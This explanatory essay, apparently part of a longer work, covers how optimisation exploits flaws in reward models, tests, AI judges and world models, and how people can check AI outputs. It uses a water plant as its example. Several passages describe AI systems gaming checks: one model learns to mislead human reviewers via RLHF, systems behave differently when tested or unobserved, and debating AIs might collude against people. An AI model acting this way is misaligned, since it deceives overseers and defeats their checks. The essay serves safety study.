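In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true value of a language model's answers changes as optimisation against a reward model increases. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" scores instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised answers against one of these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

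Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 samples and 3.2 for 60,000. The gain in gold score, R, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where the model adjusts itself to earn higher scores.

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's flaws then lower it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

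Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers that differ from anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

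Encouragingly, larger reward models were harder to exploit. A larger language model also did not exploit its reward model any faster, as the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But the researchers cautioned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that are. Current models are far more capable, so these curves are better evidence about undirected selection than about a planner that understands its grader.

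Some training methods learn from people's preferences directly and have no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. The errors are presumably in what the model has learned about people's preferences, whether or not that is stored in a separate reward model.

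*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much search a given amount of human feedback can support. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, more search brings no further benefit and may do harm. For best-of-n, K is close to log n, so the number of samples can safely grow only roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

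Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The peaks closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 in one setting, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well at 0.990. Both curves flatten quickly. Under the square-root formula, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, such as from a thousand to a trillion. Making a learned check withstand a much longer search therefore takes far more feedback.

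### Candidates that pass or fail

Many checks give no score and only accept or reject. Suppose a search draws candidates independently and submits each to the check until one passes. A fraction g of the candidates are good and pass, and a fraction b are bad and pass. The check rejects the rest, and a rejection doesn't change the odds for the next candidate. When one finally passes, the chance that it is bad is therefore

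b / (g + b).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. It affects only the chance that anything passes, which is 1 − (1 − g − b)ⁿ after n attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same limit, showing that more samples can raise the share of correct answers only up to a fixed maximum.

Suppose the engineer's check lets through one bad candidate per million drawn. The table shows how the risk changes as good candidates become rarer.

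| Good candidates that pass (g) | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the accepted one is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 91,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 500,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 909,000 | 91% |

The check is equally strict in every row, but the tasks get harder. A check that is very reliable for a routine pump program may be nearly worthless for a plan to cut the whole plant's electricity use by a third, if almost no candidate plan achieves that.

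*Odds Law* (2026) states the same result in odds. A check multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by the rate at which it accepts correct proposals, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of proposals are correct, and the check accepts 90% of correct proposals and 1% of wrong ones. The check multiplies the odds by 90, from 1:99 to 90:99, so 48% of the accepted proposals are correct. If only one proposal in 10,000 were correct, less than 1% of those accepted by the same check would be correct.

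Several studies of AI-written mathematics and code fit this account. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) sorted mathematical problems by how many attempts a model needed before one passed an automatic check, and had human experts re-examine answers that passed. The more attempts a problem had taken, the more of its accepted answers were wrong. AI judges that re-examined the answers underestimated how many were wrong.

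Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that passed the tests in two coding benchmarks. Weaker models, which wrote correct programs less often, also had more false passes (incorrect programs that passed the tests), so resampling a weak model could not make it as accurate as a sufficiently strong one. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm from false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

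Strong models also produce false passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and applied them to 11,041 patches by the 30 highest-ranked AI agents. All had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or almost 20%.

A better model writes good candidates more often, which raises g and lowers the risk on any given task. The risk rises again if people respond by assigning it harder tasks, until good candidates are as rare as before. The engineer can ask the vendor how many drafts the system discarded before one passed. A pump program that passed at the first attempt deserves more trust than a plant-wide plan that passed at the 900,000th, even if they passed identical tests.

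Estimating b is harder than counting attempts. To be 95% confident that a check accepts fewer than one bad candidate in a million, the engineer would have to run about 3 million known bad candidates through it without a single false pass. Those candidates would also have to resemble the ones the search produces, including the subtle failures, because an archive of crude mistakes would make the check look much more reliable than it is.

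Running the same check again helps less than adding an independent one, because a checker that overlooks a mistake once is likely to overlook it again. If two checks make independent mistakes and each passes one bad candidate in 1,000, together they pass only one in a million. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proved that a majority vote over several runs of a checker improves the accuracy of accepted answers only if it lowers the ratio of false acceptances to true ones. A second check based on different information, such as a physical model of the tanks instead of another replay of the recording, is more likely to lower this ratio.

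### Searches that learn from rejections

The formula b / (g + b) assumes that the search draws every candidate in the same way. A system that learns from rejections changes the fractions g and b as it searches.

Suppose g and b start at one in 1,000 and one in a million, and each round of feedback doubles b, the fraction of candidates that are bad and pass, while g stays the same. After ten rounds, b has grown about a thousandfold and half of the accepted candidates are bad, even though the check is no weaker and the engineer's original measurement of b was correct at the time. The bad share of accepted candidates would have stayed at 0.1% for as long as g doubled too.

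How often a search exploits errors in a check depends on whether the feedback teaches the system more about the task or about the check. The pump program's author received stretches of the recording where the program's output was wrong, which mostly helps to fix real faults. A list of the phrases a reviewer objected to would mostly help to avoid those phrases. False passes can also build on one another. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI-driven discovery, points out that when a system reuses accepted results to generate new ones, any false results among them influence later candidates. As new valid results become rarer, even a small rate of false passes can mean that most of the results the system adds are invalid.

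A search aimed directly at a check's errors can find them with very little computation. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described an early example in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan. In a simulated penalty shootout, a kicker had trained for at least 500 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the kicker and trained a new goalkeeper against it for at most 20 million. The goalkeeper learned to fall over and wriggle on the ground, and the kicker often failed to kick the ball or fell over too.

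A goalkeeper that moved at random had no such effect, so strange movements alone were not enough. When the researchers hid the goalkeeper's position from the kicker, the attack stopped working, but the kicker then did badly against normal opponents. Gleave compared the frozen kicker to a chess player with amnesia, whose opponent can replay the same game until some move causes a blunder. An automatic test that never changes is vulnerable in the same way if a utility lets a vendor keep resubmitting programs to it.

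Gleave expected programs that look several moves ahead to be much harder to fool. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, looking ahead did make the Go program KataGo harder to exploit, but the 2022 attack on it still worked when KataGo took 10 million search steps per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. The same attack worked against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, though the attackers had not trained against either.

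In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Go has simple rules and a clear winner, so a check on plans for a water plant should, if anything, be harder to defend.

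Language models that judge other models' answers have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, reports a false-pass rate of about 34% for one judge on a set of mathematical problems when no one was trying to fool it. When researchers searched for text that a judge would wrongly accept, the rate rose above 90% for 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and problem set. Those results are an upper bound. More realistic attacks succeeded between 27.5% and 58% of the time on some judges and at most 23% on others. Simple tricks had little effect on checkers trained only to classify answers as right or wrong. The choice of checker therefore matters, but a checker's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its error rate under attack.

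These results give some support to Turner's doubt that anyone will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor. They do not show that every capable system will attack its grader, because in each case researchers built the search to find errors.

### Planning inside a learned model

A system can also exploit errors before it shows anyone a plan. Many planners use a learned world model, a network that uses past data to predict the result of each action. The planner tests thousands of action sequences in the model and keeps the one with the best predicted result. Each prediction is the true result plus an error, so the optimizer's curse applies to the plans. The curse can be severe because errors accumulate over a long sequence and the planner can steer into situations that the training data never covered.

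David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated this in *World Models* (2018). They trained a network to predict what happens in a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. A second program then learned to play entirely inside the network's simulation of the game. It found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever launching a fireball. In the version where this was easiest, the program survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for a player that moved at random.

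Ha and Schmidhuber got better results by making the model's predictions more random, so that a trick that depended on one precise mistake no longer worked reliably. At the best setting, the player survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. Too much randomness made the model's version of the game so hard that the player learned less. They could identify the best setting only by testing in the real game, and such testing is harder when the real system is a town's water supply.

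For the plant, suppose a simulator has learned from a year of recordings in which operators always kept the tanks at least a third full. The planner finds that letting them run lower saves electricity. The simulator has no data on such levels, so its prediction of whether the pumps will draw in air could be wrong in either direction. If the prediction is too pessimistic, the planner avoids those levels and nobody notices the error, but if it is too optimistic, the planner uses them. A plan that takes the plant outside its recorded range therefore needs separate evidence, however accurate the simulator is on average. A planner can exploit errors in hand-written world models in the same way.

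### Limiting the search

If a long search finds errors that a short one misses, designers can limit the search. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a precise way to do this, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the schedules that experienced engineers would write. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

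With q equal to 1%, each schedule in the top hundredth is 100 times as likely to be chosen as under the base distribution, and the rest are never chosen. If a schedule drawn from the base distribution causes $20 of damage on average, the quantilizer's average damage can't exceed $2,000, even if every harmful schedule ranks in the top hundredth. In general, a quantilizer multiplies the expected damage by at most 1/q. This bound holds for any measure of damage that is never negative, however wrong the score is, and nobody has to know which schedules are harmful.

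Similar bounds apply to other kinds of search. Keeping the best of n samples multiplies the expected harm by at most n, because the harm from the chosen sample can't exceed the combined harm from all n. Sampling until something passes a check multiplies it by at most 1/(g + b), the average number of attempts. If one in ten million samples is a good plan (g) and one in a million is a false pass (b), the factor is about 909,000.

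The bound is useless when 1/q times the expected harm from a base schedule is unacceptable. If one base schedule in a million would poison the town's water, q = 1% keeps the risk to at most one in 10,000, but q = 1 in a million allows any risk up to certainty. The bound also depends on the base distribution. If a powerful model drafts the schedules, they may include clever and dangerous plans that no engineer would write, and then the expected harm is unknown. Risk also accumulates with repeated use, since 1,000 decisions a year can bring 1,000 times the risk of one, and several schedules that are harmless individually might do damage together.

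Marklund and colleagues reached a related conclusion about limited optimisation. In their model, an agent that fully optimises a flawed objective ends up worse than one that acts without any information, unless people supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. With even a little of this information, however, some objective, optimised to some limited degree, does better than acting without information. The theorem proves that such a combination exists but does not provide a way to find it. The main result also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, though they argue that relaxing this assumption would not remove the problem.

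How useful a quantilizer is to the utility depends on how much electricity the utility wants to save. Perhaps one in a hundred of the schedules engineers might write would save a tenth of the electricity, and picking from those carries a modest, calculable risk. If almost none would save a third, the system has to search far outside what engineers would write, and the bound no longer offers any protection.

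## Judging which outputs people can check

How often a check fails depends on what people are checking. An engineer who rarely misses a fault in a ten-line pump program may miss many in a plan for the whole plant. A utility can lower its risk by asking the AI only for outputs that people are good at checking, provided enough useful outputs are of that kind.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

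Many people expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one. Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea for a class of problems called *NP*, in which a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. For example, finding a route past 50 pumping stations that stays under a given length can take an enormous search, but anyone can add up the length of a proposed route. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

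Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, thinks checking work is also often easier than doing it in ordinary life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it.

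Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, that is, eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every submitted program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that a reviewer doesn't have to determine whether each program halts. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches tall, the buyer would need very precise instruments to check it, but can ask for a taller one instead. In the same way, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. The engineer at the water plant could reject any control program containing a loop without an obvious limit, without working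 out whether the loop would stop.

Wentworth thought this strategy would be much weaker against an adversary, who might look for programs that seem clear to the reviewer but aren't. Christiano expected that someone could then point out the trick, and the program would no longer seem clear.

Rejecting every unclear plan also slows the search, and it may not make the plant safer. Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 is good and one in a million is a false pass, so that about 0.1% of accepted plans are bad. If only one good plan in 100 is clear, rejecting unclear plans makes the search take about 100 times as long. If the new rule also removes 999 of every 1,000 false passes, the bad share of accepted plans falls to 0.01%. If it removes none of them, because the misleading plans all look clear, the bad share rises to 9%. The rule therefore makes the plant safer only if it removes a larger share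 of the false passes than of the good plans. And if no plan that saves a third of the electricity is clear, the engineer has to settle for a smaller saving.

### Faults that nobody thinks to look for

Even an output that seems clear can have faults in places where nobody looks. Wentworth gives the example of office furniture, where a buyer can easily check that a chair holds a person's weight. But Wentworth has often had a sore neck after hours at a desk, and found only on examination that the chair, desk and screen were forcing the neck into an awkward angle. People can safely delegate the properties of a product that they can easily check, but those may not include all the properties they care about, or all the ones they need in order to survive.

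Others in the same discussion answered that a chair's main purpose is easy to check, and that people constantly benefit from things they could never make, such as computers and watertight bottles. That is true of goods from ordinary manufacturers, but the outputs of a powerful search are harder to check, because the search will worsen an unmeasured property whenever doing so improves the score. For example, switching pumps on and off to follow the price of electricity lowers the bill, but each switch can send a pressure surge through the pipes. If the score includes only the bill, a longer search will tend to find schedules with more surges, and the pipes may not crack until years later.

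Learning which properties to check can also take most of the effort. One critic of Christiano's view guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, including discovering the attacks it must withstand. Cryptographers still can't prove that AES is secure. Christiano accepted that people often make mistakes here, but maintained that recognising a good cipher, or a successful attack on one, is easier than inventing it.

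Part of this disagreement is about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. That chance is enough when the utility can tolerate an occasional miss and the system has something to lose from being caught, but neither condition holds for a one-off plan that could poison the town's water.

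### Outputs powerful enough to save the world

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. It includes the claim that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use once people have checked it. By saving the world, he means doing something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal AI. He argues that people would want an AI for this because it considers options they don't, so they can't foresee everything its plan would do. If they could fully understand the effects of its actions in advance, it would be weaker than they are in that field.

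Yudkowsky compares this to sending an air conditioner's design to the thirteenth century. A reader then could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody had yet discovered.

Christiano replied that the claim doesn't fit experience in research and development, where checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it. He also expects AI to improve gradually enough that safety doesn't have to come from a single decisive output. People could use each generation of systems to help oversee the next and to catch failures while they are still small. Each contribution might then be modest enough for people to check.

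The air conditioner partly supports both sides. A medieval builder who couldn't follow the design could still build it and feel the cold air. But that test covers only the effects someone thinks to measure. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons as coolants from the 1930s, and these looked much safer than the gases they replaced because they were neither flammable nor very toxic. Chemists realised only in 1974 that they damage the ozone layer. The damage had gone unnoticed without anyone hiding it, because nobody had thought to look for it.

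### Checking the output or checking its source

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes verifying an output from verifying the process that produced it. This helps explain why a test that works well on human products may be less reliable for an AI's. In the paper's example, a buyer who measures how much electricity a solar cell produces is verifying the output, while a buyer who trusts the cell because the company has made many good ones is verifying the process. An auditor's report counts as evidence about the output only if the auditor's reliability doesn't depend on the maker's, so a report from an auditor that the company funds and staffs adds little. Chang and Khan's replay software had a mild form of this problem, because the model under test had helped write it.

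Carlsmith's nearest example of pure output verification is factoring. If someone asks for the two prime factors of a number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, and wrong factors will fail the check however intelligent their source. Hardly any other check depends so little on who produced the output. A few standard tests are convincing for a solar cell from an ordinary company, but a vastly more capable designer might be able to build a cell that passes those tests and doesn't work as intended. A buyer who relies on the tests also assumes, usually without noticing, that nobody would or could do this.

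As AI systems become more capable, the same tests provide less assurance, and people need more evidence about where the output came from. One kind of evidence comes from easier problems. If people can check a system's answers to physics problems at two levels of difficulty, and training on the first level leads to good answers on the second, they may have some reason to trust its answers at a third, harder level that they can't check. This argument fails if the system can tell which answers people can check and behaves differently on the rest. People can also keep some measuring instruments out of training and use them to see whether the system has learned to tamper with the others.

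Carlsmith suspects that people could check much of what they want from advanced AI, such as a cure for cancer, at least to the standard they apply to other products. For stranger technologies, people could ask the AI to teach them how a device works before they let it build one. That would be slower, and a less careful competitor might skip this step.

### How well people review AI work

Experiments with human reviewers give some idea of how well ordinary checking works. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had reviewers judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained to earn human approval. For questions about long passages of text, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests.

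Training raised approval but barely improved correctness. When the training reward imitated human judgements of answers to such questions, the share of wrong answers that the readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a more general reward, built from chatbot users' preferences, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On the programming problems, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

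In the programming experiment, the search found the errors in the check. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the reviewers' tests. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. A method that had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted misbehaviour in another model did no better than chance here. The models were small and the reviewers hurried, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but the model learned to mislead reviewers without being told to.

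Reviewers can also do badly when the model was not trained against them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and let them question an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually right, but they answered only 71% of the questions correctly, fewer than if they had always accepted its answer.

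In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by the model whose answers they were checking. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

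In 72 conversations in the first study, participants reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Recchia and colleagues point out that these methods wouldn't work on a competent deceiver, or on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

Human checking worked better when people judged only the cases where they could improve on the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts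 for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when the raters also saw the search results and quotations the AI had gathered. When Jain and colleagues also showed them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, the raters relied on the AI too much. The benefit of showing only evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice, so help that works at first may need replacing later. The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, because it would not send a person any sentence on which the AI was confidently mistaken or had reason to appear confident.

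Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. A check that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 56% of wrong ones improves the odds that an accepted output is correct by a factor of only 1.6. The experts also seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they had noticed a problem with it. The utility should therefore record both whether a reviewer objects and what changes as a result.

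### Debates and critics

Christiano's answer to hidden faults was that someone else could point them out. A defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker has put all their effort into hiding, but confirming the flaw is often easy once a critic has located it. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they were shown it. Wentworth objected that people wouldn't notice the cases where this fails, and that juries are notoriously unreliable even though each side has a lawyer to expose the other's errors. Christiano suggested testing this in cases where the truth eventually comes out. For instance, if a reviewer can't follow an argument that some software is insecure, the person making the argument can still prove it by breaking in.

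In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a formal version of this idea called *debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than maintaining one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. But in the 140 sessions where a judge started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.

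Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar benefit in a larger study, which comprised five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant again brought no improvement. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

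These are real gains, but each question had only two answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Group discussion could also make judgments worse. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. An engineer who wants several opinions should therefore collect them separately before the judges confer.

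A utility that reviews thousands of outputs would want AI judges, but the results for them are less consistent. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a possible reason for such differences. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

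The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, cutting the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic's opinion to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the engineer should measure beforehand whether the critic is better than the reviewer at spotting bad plans, and whether the reviewer verifies the critic's objections. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, so using one instead may also save money.

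The judge in a debate is itself a check that needs protecting. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that models trained to win debates will exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Yudkowsky expects debate to fail for very advanced systems, which might be able to inspect each other's code and strike bargains at people's expense. The experiments can't settle whether he is right, because neither side had anything to gain from such a bargain.

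### Arguments too long to inspect

Suppose the plan for the water plant comes with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. An engineer with time to read 50 steps chosen at random has a 5% chance of reading the wrong one. Debate could in principle solve this by directing the engineer to that step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to some software, and another claims that one function gives the wrong result. The first traces through the function to defend it. The second disputes a single step, where the function calls a library, and they turn out to disagree about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in an idealised mathematical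 setting, a judge has to inspect very little of a debate, even for complex problems.

Debate works only if the honest side can find the error. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so difficult that the opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose in earlier experiments without anyone trying to produce it. A judge who sees a long argument that nobody can fault can't tell whether it is sound or just too obscure for anyone to find the error.

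Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy puts the burden of proof on the first AI, the prover. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and a second AI, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find an estimate that is clearly wrong, the estimator wins. An estimator that suspects a flaw but can't find it can give low probabilities to many of the claims, so an obscure argument fails. Under the mathematical assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, without needing much more computing power than the prover.

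The method rejects arguments whose conclusions depend on very precise probabilities, including some that are correct. Suppose a plan is safe only if 200 valves all close on time, and they fail independently. If each is 99.9% reliable, the plan works 82% of the time, but at 99% it works only 13% of the time. Such an argument is fragile because nobody can estimate a valve's reliability that precisely. A plan with several backup pumps, any one of which is enough, is much easier to defend. Preferring such plans is reasonable for a water plant anyway, but in some fields the only available arguments may be fragile.

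The paper's history shows that errors can get past careful readers. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because that version defined this kind of stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Several theorems limit how well AI systems can be checked. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure for certifying that an AI system is aligned can be sound, general and tractable at once. A *sound* procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A *general* one covers every possible input and turns away no aligned system. A *tractable* one finishes in a reasonable time. A procedure can have any two of these properties. For example, it can be sound and tractable if it covers only a limited range of inputs.

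One of the three barriers is that two systems can give the same output for every input and still differ inside, and Agarwal counts one as aligned and the other not. That difference doesn't matter to the engineer, who acts only on outputs. The other two barriers are more serious. Checking a large network against every input can take impossibly long, and no finite set of tests can establish how a system behaves on an unlimited range of inputs.

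Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter outside a model can be guaranteed to recognise harmful outputs in every case. They also note that a filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognise.

Both results concern a check that must work in every case. Agarwal's must certify a whole system for all inputs, and Ball and colleagues' must work for any model and any definition of harm. The engineer has an easier job because they can ask for one pump program of a simple kind, state the range of tank levels in which it may run, and reject it if the check is inconclusive. Similarly, Turing's theorem doesn't stop anyone from recognising a program that obviously halts. But the theorems do mean the engineer can't put one general-purpose filter between a powerful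 AI and the plant and trust everything that gets through.

### Sorting outputs before using them

The engineer can sort outputs by how people would discover errors in them. Different errors in the same output may be found in different ways. A control program might come with a proof that the pump never exceeds a set speed, but only a trial will show how much electricity the program saves. The engineer should list every way the output could do serious harm and treat the output according to the one that is hardest to check.

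1. **Provable.** The requirement is precise enough for a program to check a proof of it, as with a limit on pump speed. The engineer then depends on the proof checker and on the description of the plant, and needs to know very little about the AI.
2. **Testable without lasting harm.** People can try the output somewhere that failure is cheap and reversible, for example on one pump at night with an operator standing by. The trial has to run long enough for the harm to appear and include the rare conditions that matter. A week's trial can confirm a lower electricity bill but can't rule out cracked pipes in five years.
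3. **Reviewable with help.** Nobody can prove or safely test the claim, but a person can follow the argument for it with the help of an independent critic. The utility should first measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch in outputs of this kind, and use the output only if it could survive the errors they miss. If they catch 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, that limits this class to mistakes the utility can afford.
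4. **Not to be used.** This class includes a plan whose safety rests on an argument that nobody can follow, when a mistake could do lasting harm. A good record on other tasks isn't enough to move it into a better class, because the system may behave differently where nobody can check it. The engineer can send the plan back and ask for a simpler one, or for the same plan in smaller parts. Each part then needs sorting again, and so does the combination, since valves that are safe to close one at a time may burst a pipe if they all close together.

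## Writing the world model and the safety specification

The safest outputs to act on are those with a proof that a program can check. To prove that a control program won't overfill a tank, someone must first describe how the tank fills and state which levels are acceptable. The proof applies only to that description, so if it differs from the real plant, a search can still find control programs that pass the check and overfill the tank.

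### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, is the most detailed account of how to build such a guarantee. It compares testing-based AI safety to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade only after they understood the theory better. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that testing alone won't be enough for powerful AI, because testers can miss serious failures and a system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

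In their designs, the verifier uses the world model to check the AI's actions against the specification. It either shows that the actions meet the specification in the world the model describes, or puts an upper limit on the chance that they don't.

The paper grades the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if people succeeded in building it.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
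|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, only assumptions buried in the training data. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: a learned model that people test against known science. 3: a model that experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. 5: no model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties. 4: formal rules that use neural networks to recognise things. 5: rules that an AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written formal rules for safety in a broad sense. 7: everything people might want, in every context |
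| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none. 1–2: ordinary tests | 3–5: randomised tests and automated attacks. 6–7: searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has left uncovered. 9: a sound upper limit on the chance of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier of grade 8 or above. The replay test for the pump program would be grade 1 or 2. A system can mix grades, for example by using a precise model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

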